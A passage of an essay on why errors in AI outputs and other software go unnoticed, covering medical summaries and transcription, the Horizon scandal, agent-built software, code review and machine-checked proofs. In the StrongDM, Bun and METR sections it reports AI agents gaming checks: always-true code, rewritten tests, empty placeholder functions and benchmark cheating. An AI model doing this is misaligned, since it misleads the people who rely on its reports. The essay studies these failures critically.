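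It isn't known how long these errors had been there. The Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, so a patient who repeats a search may not get the answer she acted on. Like the man with the bromide, she can't easily prove what she read unless she saved it.

The investigation documented no injuries. Experts found these errors by reading, whereas the bromide case came to light only after a patient fell ill. But the lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that no one was hurt. If a woman with liver disease missed a follow-up appointment because of a summary, her doctors would see only that her disease had got worse, which happens for many reasons. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel to report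 it.

Checking summaries against their sources would catch only part of the problem. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources. But an unsupported claim may be true, and the liver ranges might have matched their sources. The experts objected that the answer left out information relevant to a particular patient, which they noticed because they knew what patients need to be told.

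Courts and charities, as well as newspapers, have since put pressure on Google. In June, a German court held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026). In November, Liver UK (2026) joined other charities in asking the British government for safety standards and monitoring.

### Words that nobody spoke

Doctors increasingly use AI systems that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Research on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, gave an early warning about such systems. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran the program on more than 13,000 short recordings, many of people with aphasia, a disorder that makes speaking difficult. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one, a remark about a boy and an umbrella became a story about killing people. The researchers judged that 38 per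 cent of the invented passages could do harm, for example by adding violence or a false medical detail.

Researchers found many of the invented passages in Whisper transcripts by transcribing the same recording twice. Real speech came out much the same both times, whereas an invented passage usually changed. They then compared the transcripts with the audio. Recordings with longer silences had more invented passages, probably because Whisper keeps predicting likely text when there is little speech to go on.

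The 1 per cent figure is for versions of Whisper that the researchers tested in 2023, on recordings that were not of medical appointments. But in October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used Nabla's medical transcription tool, which was based on Whisper. The tool had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. Nabla deleted the recordings, citing data safety, and said that clinicians had to check and approve the notes.

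Newer systems use a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note, which can introduce further errors. Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes such a system. Doctors compared 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained something that was not in the transcript, and the doctors classed 84 of these as major errors. They also found 1,712 transcript sentences with information that the notes should have included but left out, and classed 286 of these omissions as major.

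That is about four omissions per note, compared with one invention in every two or three notes. The inventions got the attention, but omissions are harder to notice in a note that reads well. The settings were experimental, some deliberately poor, and the researchers reduced the errors by changing their instructions to the model.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, though less precise. In a trial published in 2025, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI note-taking systems or to neither. Physicians who used the systems reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. They could report only the errors they noticed, so their reports can't show how many got into the records.

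Unlike most people who check AI outputs, a physician editing a note was present for the events it describes. She can remember that the patient said "my sister" or that nobody discussed antibiotics, but this advantage fades quickly if she has seen twenty other patients before she reads the note. Patients can also check their notes. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025 against the Californian provider Sharp HealthCare, Jose Saucedo alleges that he learned from his online notes that an AI system had recorded his appointment. The notes stated that he had consented, which he denies. The court would have to decide whether he is right. A clinician skimming for medical errors might easily miss such a routine sentence.

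Koenecke and colleagues could prove that Whisper had invented the passages because they still had the audio. A clinic that deletes its recordings can't settle a dispute about a note this way. If it discovers in June that its system tends to confuse two drugs, it can't search the recordings from January to May for other patients with the same error. It also can't measure last year's error rate or run a better system on the old consultations.

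Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings. Patients would not want anyone else to hear some of what they contain, and thieves may steal any that are kept. A clinic could keep a random sample for a few months, with the patients' consent, and have someone check the notes against it. This would measure the error rate while exposing far fewer conversations, but it would not help patients whose recordings were outside the sample.

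### Horizon and money that was not missing

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran, in branches across the country. Subpostmasters, the independent contractors who ran most branches, entered each sale and payment. At the end of an accounting period they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much there should be. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

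A fault could therefore create a debt when no money was missing. In October 2015, a subpostmistress in Scotland was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when her screen failed to respond properly. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu then found 112 occurrences of the fault going back to 2010. Somebody had already corrected most of them individually in the accounts.

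The subpostmasters read Horizon's totals carefully, since their livelihoods depended on them. Counting their cash gave them an independent check, and the count often didn't match Horizon's total on the day the error happened. But the Post Office treated the mismatch as evidence against the subpostmaster. Many recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He lost in the High Court in 2007 without a lawyer and had to pay £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

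The law made it hard to argue that the computer was at fault. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The Commission had accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by data entry mistakes, which leaves out the kind of silent errors that ruined the subpostmasters.

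A defendant could in principle overturn the presumption by producing some evidence of a fault, but the records that might have contained it were with the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more of this data before her trial. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to reveal faults he knew about. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people appealing against their convictions until 2020.

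More than 900 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. The error came to light because subpostmasters found one another. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, united subpostmasters in a campaign. 555 claimants sued, and they needed specialists to go through Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the first version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust" and that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

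A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained the fiction that the system's data was always accurate. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The inquiry also found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened.

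### Early and late discovery

| Case | Who relied on what | Who had read it | Available check | What exposed the error | Time | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | A man, on a chatbot's answer | He had | Asking a pharmacist | A strange blood test, then his own account | 3 months | The man |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Lawyers, on invented decisions | They had read the chatbot's text | Looking up the decisions | The opposing lawyers | 2 weeks | The opponent and the court, in time and money |
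| Deloitte | A government department, on a report | Department staff, presumably | Looking up the references | A specialist in the field | Under 8 weeks | Taxpayers and misquoted scholars |
| KPMG | Business readers, on a report | Unknown | Looking up references, asking the companies | A firm that sells AI detection | About 8 months | Misdescribed organisations and misled readers |
| Google health summaries | People searching, on medical advice | They had | Asking a doctor or charity | Experts whom a newspaper consulted | Unknown | Nobody with a documented injury |
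| Medical transcription | Doctors and patients, on notes | Doctors, with varying care | Comparing notes with recordings | Researchers who had the recordings or transcripts | Unknown | Nobody with a documented injury in these studies |
| Horizon | The Post Office and the courts, on accounts | Subpostmasters had read the totals | Counting cash, examining Fujitsu's records | The subpostmasters' campaign and lawsuit | About 20 years | Subpostmasters and their families |

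In nearly every case somebody had read at least part of the output, so reading alone does not explain why some errors were found early. The legal and consultancy cases are the easiest to compare, because the same simple check would have exposed the invented references in all of them. Avianca's lawyers did that check within two weeks because they stood to lose money if they didn't. KPMG's readers had little reason to do it, and the false references remained until a company went looking for them. Rudge fell between the two, since he had no stake in Deloitte's contract but knew the field and the people whose work the report misrepresented.

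Checking the medical cases takes more than a search. The checker has to know that someone with normal liver test results can still be seriously ill, or has to have the recording. The Guardian got that medical knowledge by asking experts, and could have done so much earlier if anyone had thought of it.

Subpostmasters checked Horizon's figures every time they counted the till, and some suspected the software from the start, so a lack of checking doesn't explain why its errors stayed hidden. The errors were among the quickest to be noticed, but subpostmasters lacked the records to prove that the software was at fault and the standing to be believed by the Post Office. Establishing the errors took about 20 years because the Post Office, which could have investigated, was also demanding that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls.

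A similar dispute could arise over an AI system's notes. If a patient says she mentioned an allergy that isn't in the record, the clinic may believe the record over her. She would be in a better position than a subpostmaster if the clinic still had its recording of the visit and let her hear it.

### The errors that are missing from the table

The table includes only errors that somebody discovered, which distorts almost any conclusion drawn from it. Suppose that in one year AI systems invent 1,000 references and omit 1,000 medical conditions, and that people find 600 of the invented references but only 10 of the omissions. Invented references would then make up 98 per cent of a catalogue of known errors, although the two kinds of error were equally common. Charlotin's database is valuable, but it is large partly because court cases are easy to look up.

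The documented harms are also a biased sample, because doctors are more likely to publish a report on bromism than on a patient who had a slightly worse year after going without a useful drug on an AI system's advice.

The times in the table probably also understate how long errors stay hidden. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so no error in its answers can yet have stayed hidden for more than about four years. An error from its first weeks that took as long to come out as Horizon's did would come out in 2042. This is partly why the AI cases look much quicker than Horizon.

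## Can tests and proof checkers replace a human reader?

People who read the output missed many of the documented errors. Some programmers now rely on tests instead of reading the code, and mathematicians have begun to receive computer-checked proofs that hardly anyone can follow. Tests and proof checkers both depend on a specification, a statement of what a program, proof or answer is supposed to do or show. They can only compare the work with all or part of that specification.

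### A software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's systems each employee may use. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, and two colleagues formed a team that would have AI agents do all the programming. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's rules forbid humans to write or review code. He calls the result a software factory.

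The agents did not get far until the team added tests, and then the agents started taking shortcuts. One shortcut was a program that always returned "true". Suppose a test checks that an employee with permission can open a file. Such a program would pass, but it would also let fired employees open the file. An agent could even rewrite a test to match the code if both were in the same place.

The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. McCarthy compares them to examples that machine-learning researchers hold back from training so they can test a model on data it has not seen.

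Running these scenarios on real services would have been slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so the team built working imitations of six services, including the messaging service Slack and the login service Okta. It can now run thousands of scenarios an hour. The programmer Simon Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that coding agents wrote the imitations from each service's public documentation. The agents also had to make the imitations work with popular software libraries for the real services. Because those libraries already existed, this gives some independent evidence that the imitations are accurate. But if the real Slack does something that neither the documentation nor the libraries reveal, StrongDM's program could pass every scenario and still fail for a customer.

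A language model can judge whether a run went well. McCarthy defines satisfaction as the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user.

A single percentage doesn't show which scenarios fail. If agents run each of 100 scenarios 100 times and the judge approves 9,900 runs, satisfaction is 99 per cent. That could mean that every scenario failed once, or that one scenario failed every time and the others never did. The failing scenario might be the one in which a company withdraws a former employee's access. The judge can also be wrong. If 95 per cent of runs are really satisfactory, and the judge approves all of these and three in five of the others, the reported figure will be 98 per cent.

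McCarthy describes how the factory works but publishes neither a satisfaction rate nor the number of faults that customers found later, so his account doesn't show how well it works.

Willison found the hidden scenarios fascinating and compared them to an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. He also said that security software was the last thing one would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. His main doubt was the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, and Willison wrote that the methods would interest him far less if they really added $20,000 a month per engineer.

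Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises more doubts about the judge. If the same kind of model writes and evaluates the code, both may overlook the same mistake. The paper also discusses what StrongDM could tell a customer who asked how the product was made. The honest answer would be that agents wrote it, other agents tested it on replicas, and the score was high enough. No industry standard defines a high enough score, and software companies still use the liability disclaimers they used when people reviewed the code.

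The article's claim that no human wrote the tests seems too strong, since it also describes the team as curating the scenarios. Whoever approves a scenario decides what the software should do in it and can answer for that decision. Nobody has made that decision for cases outside the scenarios, so nobody can answer for what the code does in them.

### What more than a million checks missed

Jarred Sumner had an advantage over StrongDM because he already had a program that did what the new one was supposed to do. He created Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in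 December 2025 and makes Claude, the AI system he used.

The old version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, supervised by Sumner, translated it in 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

At least two other copies reviewed the code that each copy wrote. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. They caught many mistakes in code that looked plausible, including one that would have released the same piece of memory twice.

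Bun's tests suited the job unusually well. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions, and they made 1,386,826 separate checks on one Linux system. Sumner made sure the tests were really running. He had reason to, because when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they had replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

Every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner accepted the new code. Even so, the rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. The team has fixed them all.

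One regression came from an instruction inside an error check. Zig always runs such an instruction, but Rust omits the equivalent check, along with any instruction inside it, from the version that users receive. Everything still worked in the version that programmers use to find bugs. In another case, an agent put in a temporary number and never replaced it, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. A test would have exposed the limit only by using that many names. A person reading the line would have seen from the comment next to it that the number was temporary.

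Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. The tests had presumably passed on the Zig version too, so passing more than a million checks is weak evidence about uses of Bun that programmers did not think to test.

The Bun port still had a human reader. Sumner read through the translation rules, watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and compared much of the new code with the old side by side. The port shows that one person can responsibly accept far more code than he could read in full, at least when there is an old version to compare it with.

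Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) confirmed that it was in use by finding 563 Rust file names in his own copy of Claude Code. People would have noticed if the new version crashed often, but their silence is weaker evidence that it never gives a wrong result.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

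Most software companies have no rule against reading code, but their employees have more of it to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The engineers roughly reached it in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes.

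The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table shows the share of changes that received each kind of review.

| Kind of review | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
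| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages and the growth in volume have the same starting point, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. People also have to notice a fault before they can undo the change that caused it, so unnoticed errors would barely affect the figures.

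The missing human reviews might not have found much, since people often accept wrong AI outputs and half of all changes were already being approved without comment. But the company can't tell from its own numbers whether the AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced.

Human review has declined less in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of changes reviewed by another human stayed at about 80 per cent where there was no trace of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the share fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024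 to below 30 per cent.

### Tests that are wrong and programs that cheat

A test may contain a mistake. Developers compare coding models using benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with tests that determine whether a solution counts as correct. OpenAI audited widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and found faulty tests. If a test requires something that the task description doesn't mention, a model can solve the task properly and still fail, and its developer sees only a lower score. Somebody has to read the task, the test and the rejected solution together to find the fault.

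METR is a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. In June 2026, its score for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves 50 of 100 tasks as intended, passes the tests on another 30 by exploiting a flaw in them, and fails the remaining 20. It scores 80 per cent if the cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and about 71 per cent if the testers exclude those 30 tasks. All three scores are calculated correctly, so the testers have to decide what the score should measure. They can't do that until someone or something has gone through the attempts and found the cheating.

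### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians have argued for half a century about proofs that nobody has read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of these. They showed first that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list, and then that it cannot contain any of them, because four colours are enough for a map with one of these arrangements if they are enough for all smaller maps. So no map needs a fifth colour. A computer did the second step, for well over a thousand arrangements, and nobody could check all of its work by hand.

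The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem but denied that Appel and Haken's argument was a proof in the traditional sense. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is correct. Part of Appel and Haken's argument had been checked only by a machine. Anyone who accepts it therefore relies on evidence that the machine and its program worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who called the result a theorem had changed what they meant by a proof.

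Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused being a proof with being able to tell that something is one. People need to survey an argument to check it, but the argument is valid or invalid whether or not they do. In Teller's view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof.

Teller seems to be right about what a proof is. But Tymoczko also describes the mathematician's position accurately, and most mathematicians had been in that position before. Someone who cites a theorem from a 200-page paper without reading it relies on evidence that the referees were competent. This can be reasonable, as can relying on any expert or instrument with a good record. Appel and Haken's programs were harder to trust because they had been used for little else and had hardly any record. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of this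 worry by completing a version of the proof that Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, could verify from beginning to end.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI uses, follows the same approach as Coq. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean expands the proof until every step applies one of a few fixed logical rules, an axiom or something already proved. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

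Lean's kernel should reject a false step no matter how the proof was found, even if an AI system guessed most of it or the parts of Lean that help users write proofs contain bugs. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the computer, instead of a new set of programs for every theorem.

A user can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which Lean allows with a warning. When OpenAI published formal proofs for ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs had no such gaps. A user can also add an axiom, which Lean's kernel accepts without proof, so outsiders also need to check the list of axioms.

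None of this shows that the theorem means what its name suggests. Suppose somebody asks an AI system to prove that there is no largest prime number. The formal statement would be roughly

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ \big(p > n \ \text{ and }\ p \text{ is prime}\big)$$

which means that for every number *n* there is a larger number *p* that is prime. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Suppose the AI system instead defines a prime as any odd number greater than 1. The proof then takes one line, because 2*n* + 3 is always odd and always larger than *n*. Lean accepts it, since every step is valid, and the file is still called "no largest prime". Running the checker again will never reveal the mistake. Somebody has to read the definition.

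A contradictory assumption can make a theorem just as empty. For example, any claim is true of every number that is both smaller than 3 and larger than 5, because no such number exists.

The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and many of the definitions come from a shared library that other mathematicians have read and used. But for a problem about fluids, a reader still has to know exactly what counts as a smooth flow, a force and a solution.

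### A formal proof that does not match its paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its model had written a paper arguing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, accompanied by a formal proof in Lean. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) calls for outsiders to compile the code on a clean system, audit its imports and axioms, and confirm that the formal statements match the official versions of the problem. By 20 September it had found no announcement that anyone outside the company had completed these checks.

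A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the code with the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean code often makes stronger assumptions than the paper about how large the derivatives of certain functions can be. A result with stronger assumptions covers fewer cases, so verifying it does not establish the paper's version. The team concludes that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

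Hansen nevertheless thinks the code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

How much this matters depends on what a person wants from the proof. If the final statement in Lean is the right one, the theorem is established, however odd the steps. A physicist who only needs the result can use it without reading either version. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why smooth flows break down is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

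### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

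Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have formal proofs. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 with a formal proof and 216 without. When a result has a formal proof, a mathematician needs to read the formal statement and its definitions, and compare the paper with the code if she wants to learn from the paper. When it doesn't, somebody has to read the proof itself. OpenAI admits that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. In February it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised problems is hard to establish without expert review.

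AI-written mathematics papers are often difficult to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes how a senior colleague tried to read the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, Infobae reports, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

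The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Lean could not have accepted a complete formal version of that argument. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more errors.

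Infobae still counted three withdrawals in late November. That is a small share of 722, but the count can only include errors in manuscripts that somebody has examined closely, and it isn't clear how many have been. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs without a formal version.

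Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate how many wrong proofs to expect. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and about 3,600 led to no published result. If the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for even one in a hundred of those, somebody or something had to catch about 36 wrong proofs before the release. Outsiders don't know how many such proofs there were, or how reliably the checks caught them.

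OpenAI has been more secretive about a later result. According to Hindustan Times, it announced in October that its model had solved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has not published the 1,147-page proof, because a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other people have to rely on the committee's judgment.

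OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, states that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. People therefore know whom to blame if an argument is wrong, but they still have to find the error first.

### What somebody still has to read

Someone still has to read the specification when nobody reads the work. In Lean, the specification is the theorem's statement, the definitions and the axioms. At StrongDM it is the scenarios, and the reader's main job is to think of missing ones. Bun's old code served as most of the specification for the new code, so reviewers could spot differences without deciding afresh what Bun should do.

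Someone should also read the tests and ask what kinds of mistake each one would catch. Anyone who knows some physics can read the test in Helen's dose program and see that it would miss a wrong coefficient. The reader should also find out whether the AI system could change the tests, or the definitions in a formal proof, after seeing them.

Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small enough for experts to read, and other people can write a second one to compare it with. When a language model judges scenarios, nobody can check it by reading it, so people have to test it on runs where they already know the right verdict, including bad runs that look good.

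Much of what people want from AI systems has no such specification. Helen's dose program has one, because a physicist can state that the calculated dose must be within 2 per cent of the measured dose at every depth. No one can write a similar rule for whether the lower dose is right for Omar. That depends on his other illnesses, how he weighs the risk of burns against the risk that the tumour returns, and how the treatment works without surgery, which nobody has studied.

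Policy advice is even harder to check, because people disagree about what it should achieve. If a government asks an AI system whether to raise the minimum wage, a program can check that the figures add up and that the cited studies exist. But it can't check the recommendation without a rule for how much unemployment, if any, to accept in exchange for higher wages. Whoever writes that rule has already made much of the decision, and it is the part that other people would most want to read.

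## What makes errors come to light sooner?

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a treatment suits Omar, but a specialist could compare a few hundred summaries like his with the original studies and count how many would mislead a patient. An audit like this can expose an error before it harms anyone. Records, incident reports and lawsuits mostly help once somebody suspects a problem. Each measure addresses only some of the conditions that keep errors hidden, and each takes time, costs money or reduces privacy.

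### Reading a random sample

Audits help with errors that look normal and that nobody has checked independently. The auditor picks outputs at random and compares each with its source. If *p* is the share of outputs that contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong output, the auditor needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

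To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an auditor needs to check about 3/*p* randomly chosen outputs, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. This approximation holds for small *p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If one output in 100 is wrong, the auditor needs to check 299. The number is practically the same for a clinic with 10,000 notes as for one with a million.

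The auditor also has to recognise the error. If she recognises only a share *d* of the errors she reads, *p* × *d* replaces *p*.

| Outputs with an error | Sample if she recognises every error | Sample if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

An auditor can catch far fewer than half of the errors it reviews. IatroBench, by Karnatak and colleagues, tests whether AI systems withhold medical help that a patient needs. A language model acting as judge gave a harm score of zero to 73 per cent of the responses that a physician rated as harmful for this reason. If one output in 100 had such an omission, this judge would need to review about 1,100 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

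An organisation can estimate *d*, the chance that an auditor spots an error in an output they check, by slipping outputs with known errors into the sample. If the auditor finds 40 of 50 planted errors, *d* is about 0.8, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

The same calculation limits what a clean record proves. Like the testers' 300 error-free outputs in the earlier example, 299 clean outputs are good evidence only that the error rate is below 1 per cent. In a system with 100,000 outputs a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 errors daily. If the auditor recognises only half of all errors, her clean record shows only that fewer than about 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, and it shows nothing about errors she would never recognise.

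Audits can reveal errors sooner than waiting for people to get hurt. In the earlier example of a system with 100,000 uses a day, 10 of them harmful, about 950 harmful uses had happened by the time the first traced harm showed. Suppose auditors read 300 outputs a day and recognise every harmful one. They read 0.3 per cent of the outputs, so on average they find the first harmful one after 333 harmful uses, around day 33. If they recognise only a third of the harmful outputs, the average rises to 1,000 harmful uses, which is no better than waiting.

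At five minutes per output, this audit takes 25 hours of expert time a day. A large company can probably afford that. If a clinic with 1,000 uses a day read the same share, it would read three outputs a day and take about nine years on average to find an error that affects one use in 10,000.

Targeted checks are better than random sampling for finding errors in rare cases. If a payroll program goes wrong only for employees who adopt a child and change their hours in the same month, a random sample will almost certainly miss the error. An auditor can find it in the first payslip she opens if she thinks of this combination and asks the personnel department for a list of such employees.

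### Keeping records and telling people

An auditor can compare an output with its source only if somebody has kept both. Records also help after the first harm. In the example, when the first traced case appeared, 900 people had already received harmful outputs whose effects were not yet visible. If the hospital has logged which patients the system was used for and which version was used, it can call them in. If an update has since removed the error, an investigator can still rerun the old version.

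A log has to be kept for longer than the harm takes to appear. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, though its rules for those systems do not apply yet. Six months is long enough for a burn that appears after 90 days, but not for beams that rot after eight years.

Logs threaten privacy because other people may later get hold of them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Users had no say in the order, even if they had told the chatbot about an illness. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping only a random sample of logs. It can also give each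 person a copy of their own record and delete the rest, but an investigator then has to rely on people to keep their copies.

Errors can also come to light sooner if people are told that an AI system was involved. The applicant whom a screening system confused with a namesake didn't ask for a correction, because she didn't know there was anything to correct. American law already addresses a similar problem by requiring a landlord who rejects someone because of a tenant screening report to tell the applicant which company supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute what is in it.

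There is some evidence that this kind of access exposes errors. A 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study had 1,001 people go through their credit reports with an expert's help. About a quarter found an error that might have mattered, and about one in five got something corrected. It helped that these people knew their own debts and addresses. A patient who learns that software calculated her dose can ask who checked it, but she can't spot a wrong coefficient. And if every letter carries a notice about AI, people will probably stop reading them.

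### Reporting incidents

When a harm has many possible causes, one doctor may be unable to tell that a drug or an AI system caused it, but forty similar reports in one place can show a pattern. Drug regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects without requiring proof that the drug was the cause. Most side effects still go unreported (the median was 94 per cent in the review cited earlier), but patients usually know the name of the drug they took, and regulators can find out roughly how many people take it.

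Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to confidentially report errors that have not yet hurt anyone to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator will generally not penalize a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days. This gives people a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. The system has received more than two million reports, but they can't show how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary.

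Reports of near misses can bring errors to light much sooner. Suppose users of the system in the example notice and report one in 200 harmful outputs before acting on it. The first report then comes after 200 harmful outputs on average, compared with 950 if everyone waits for an injury, because nobody has to wait 90 days for the effects to show.

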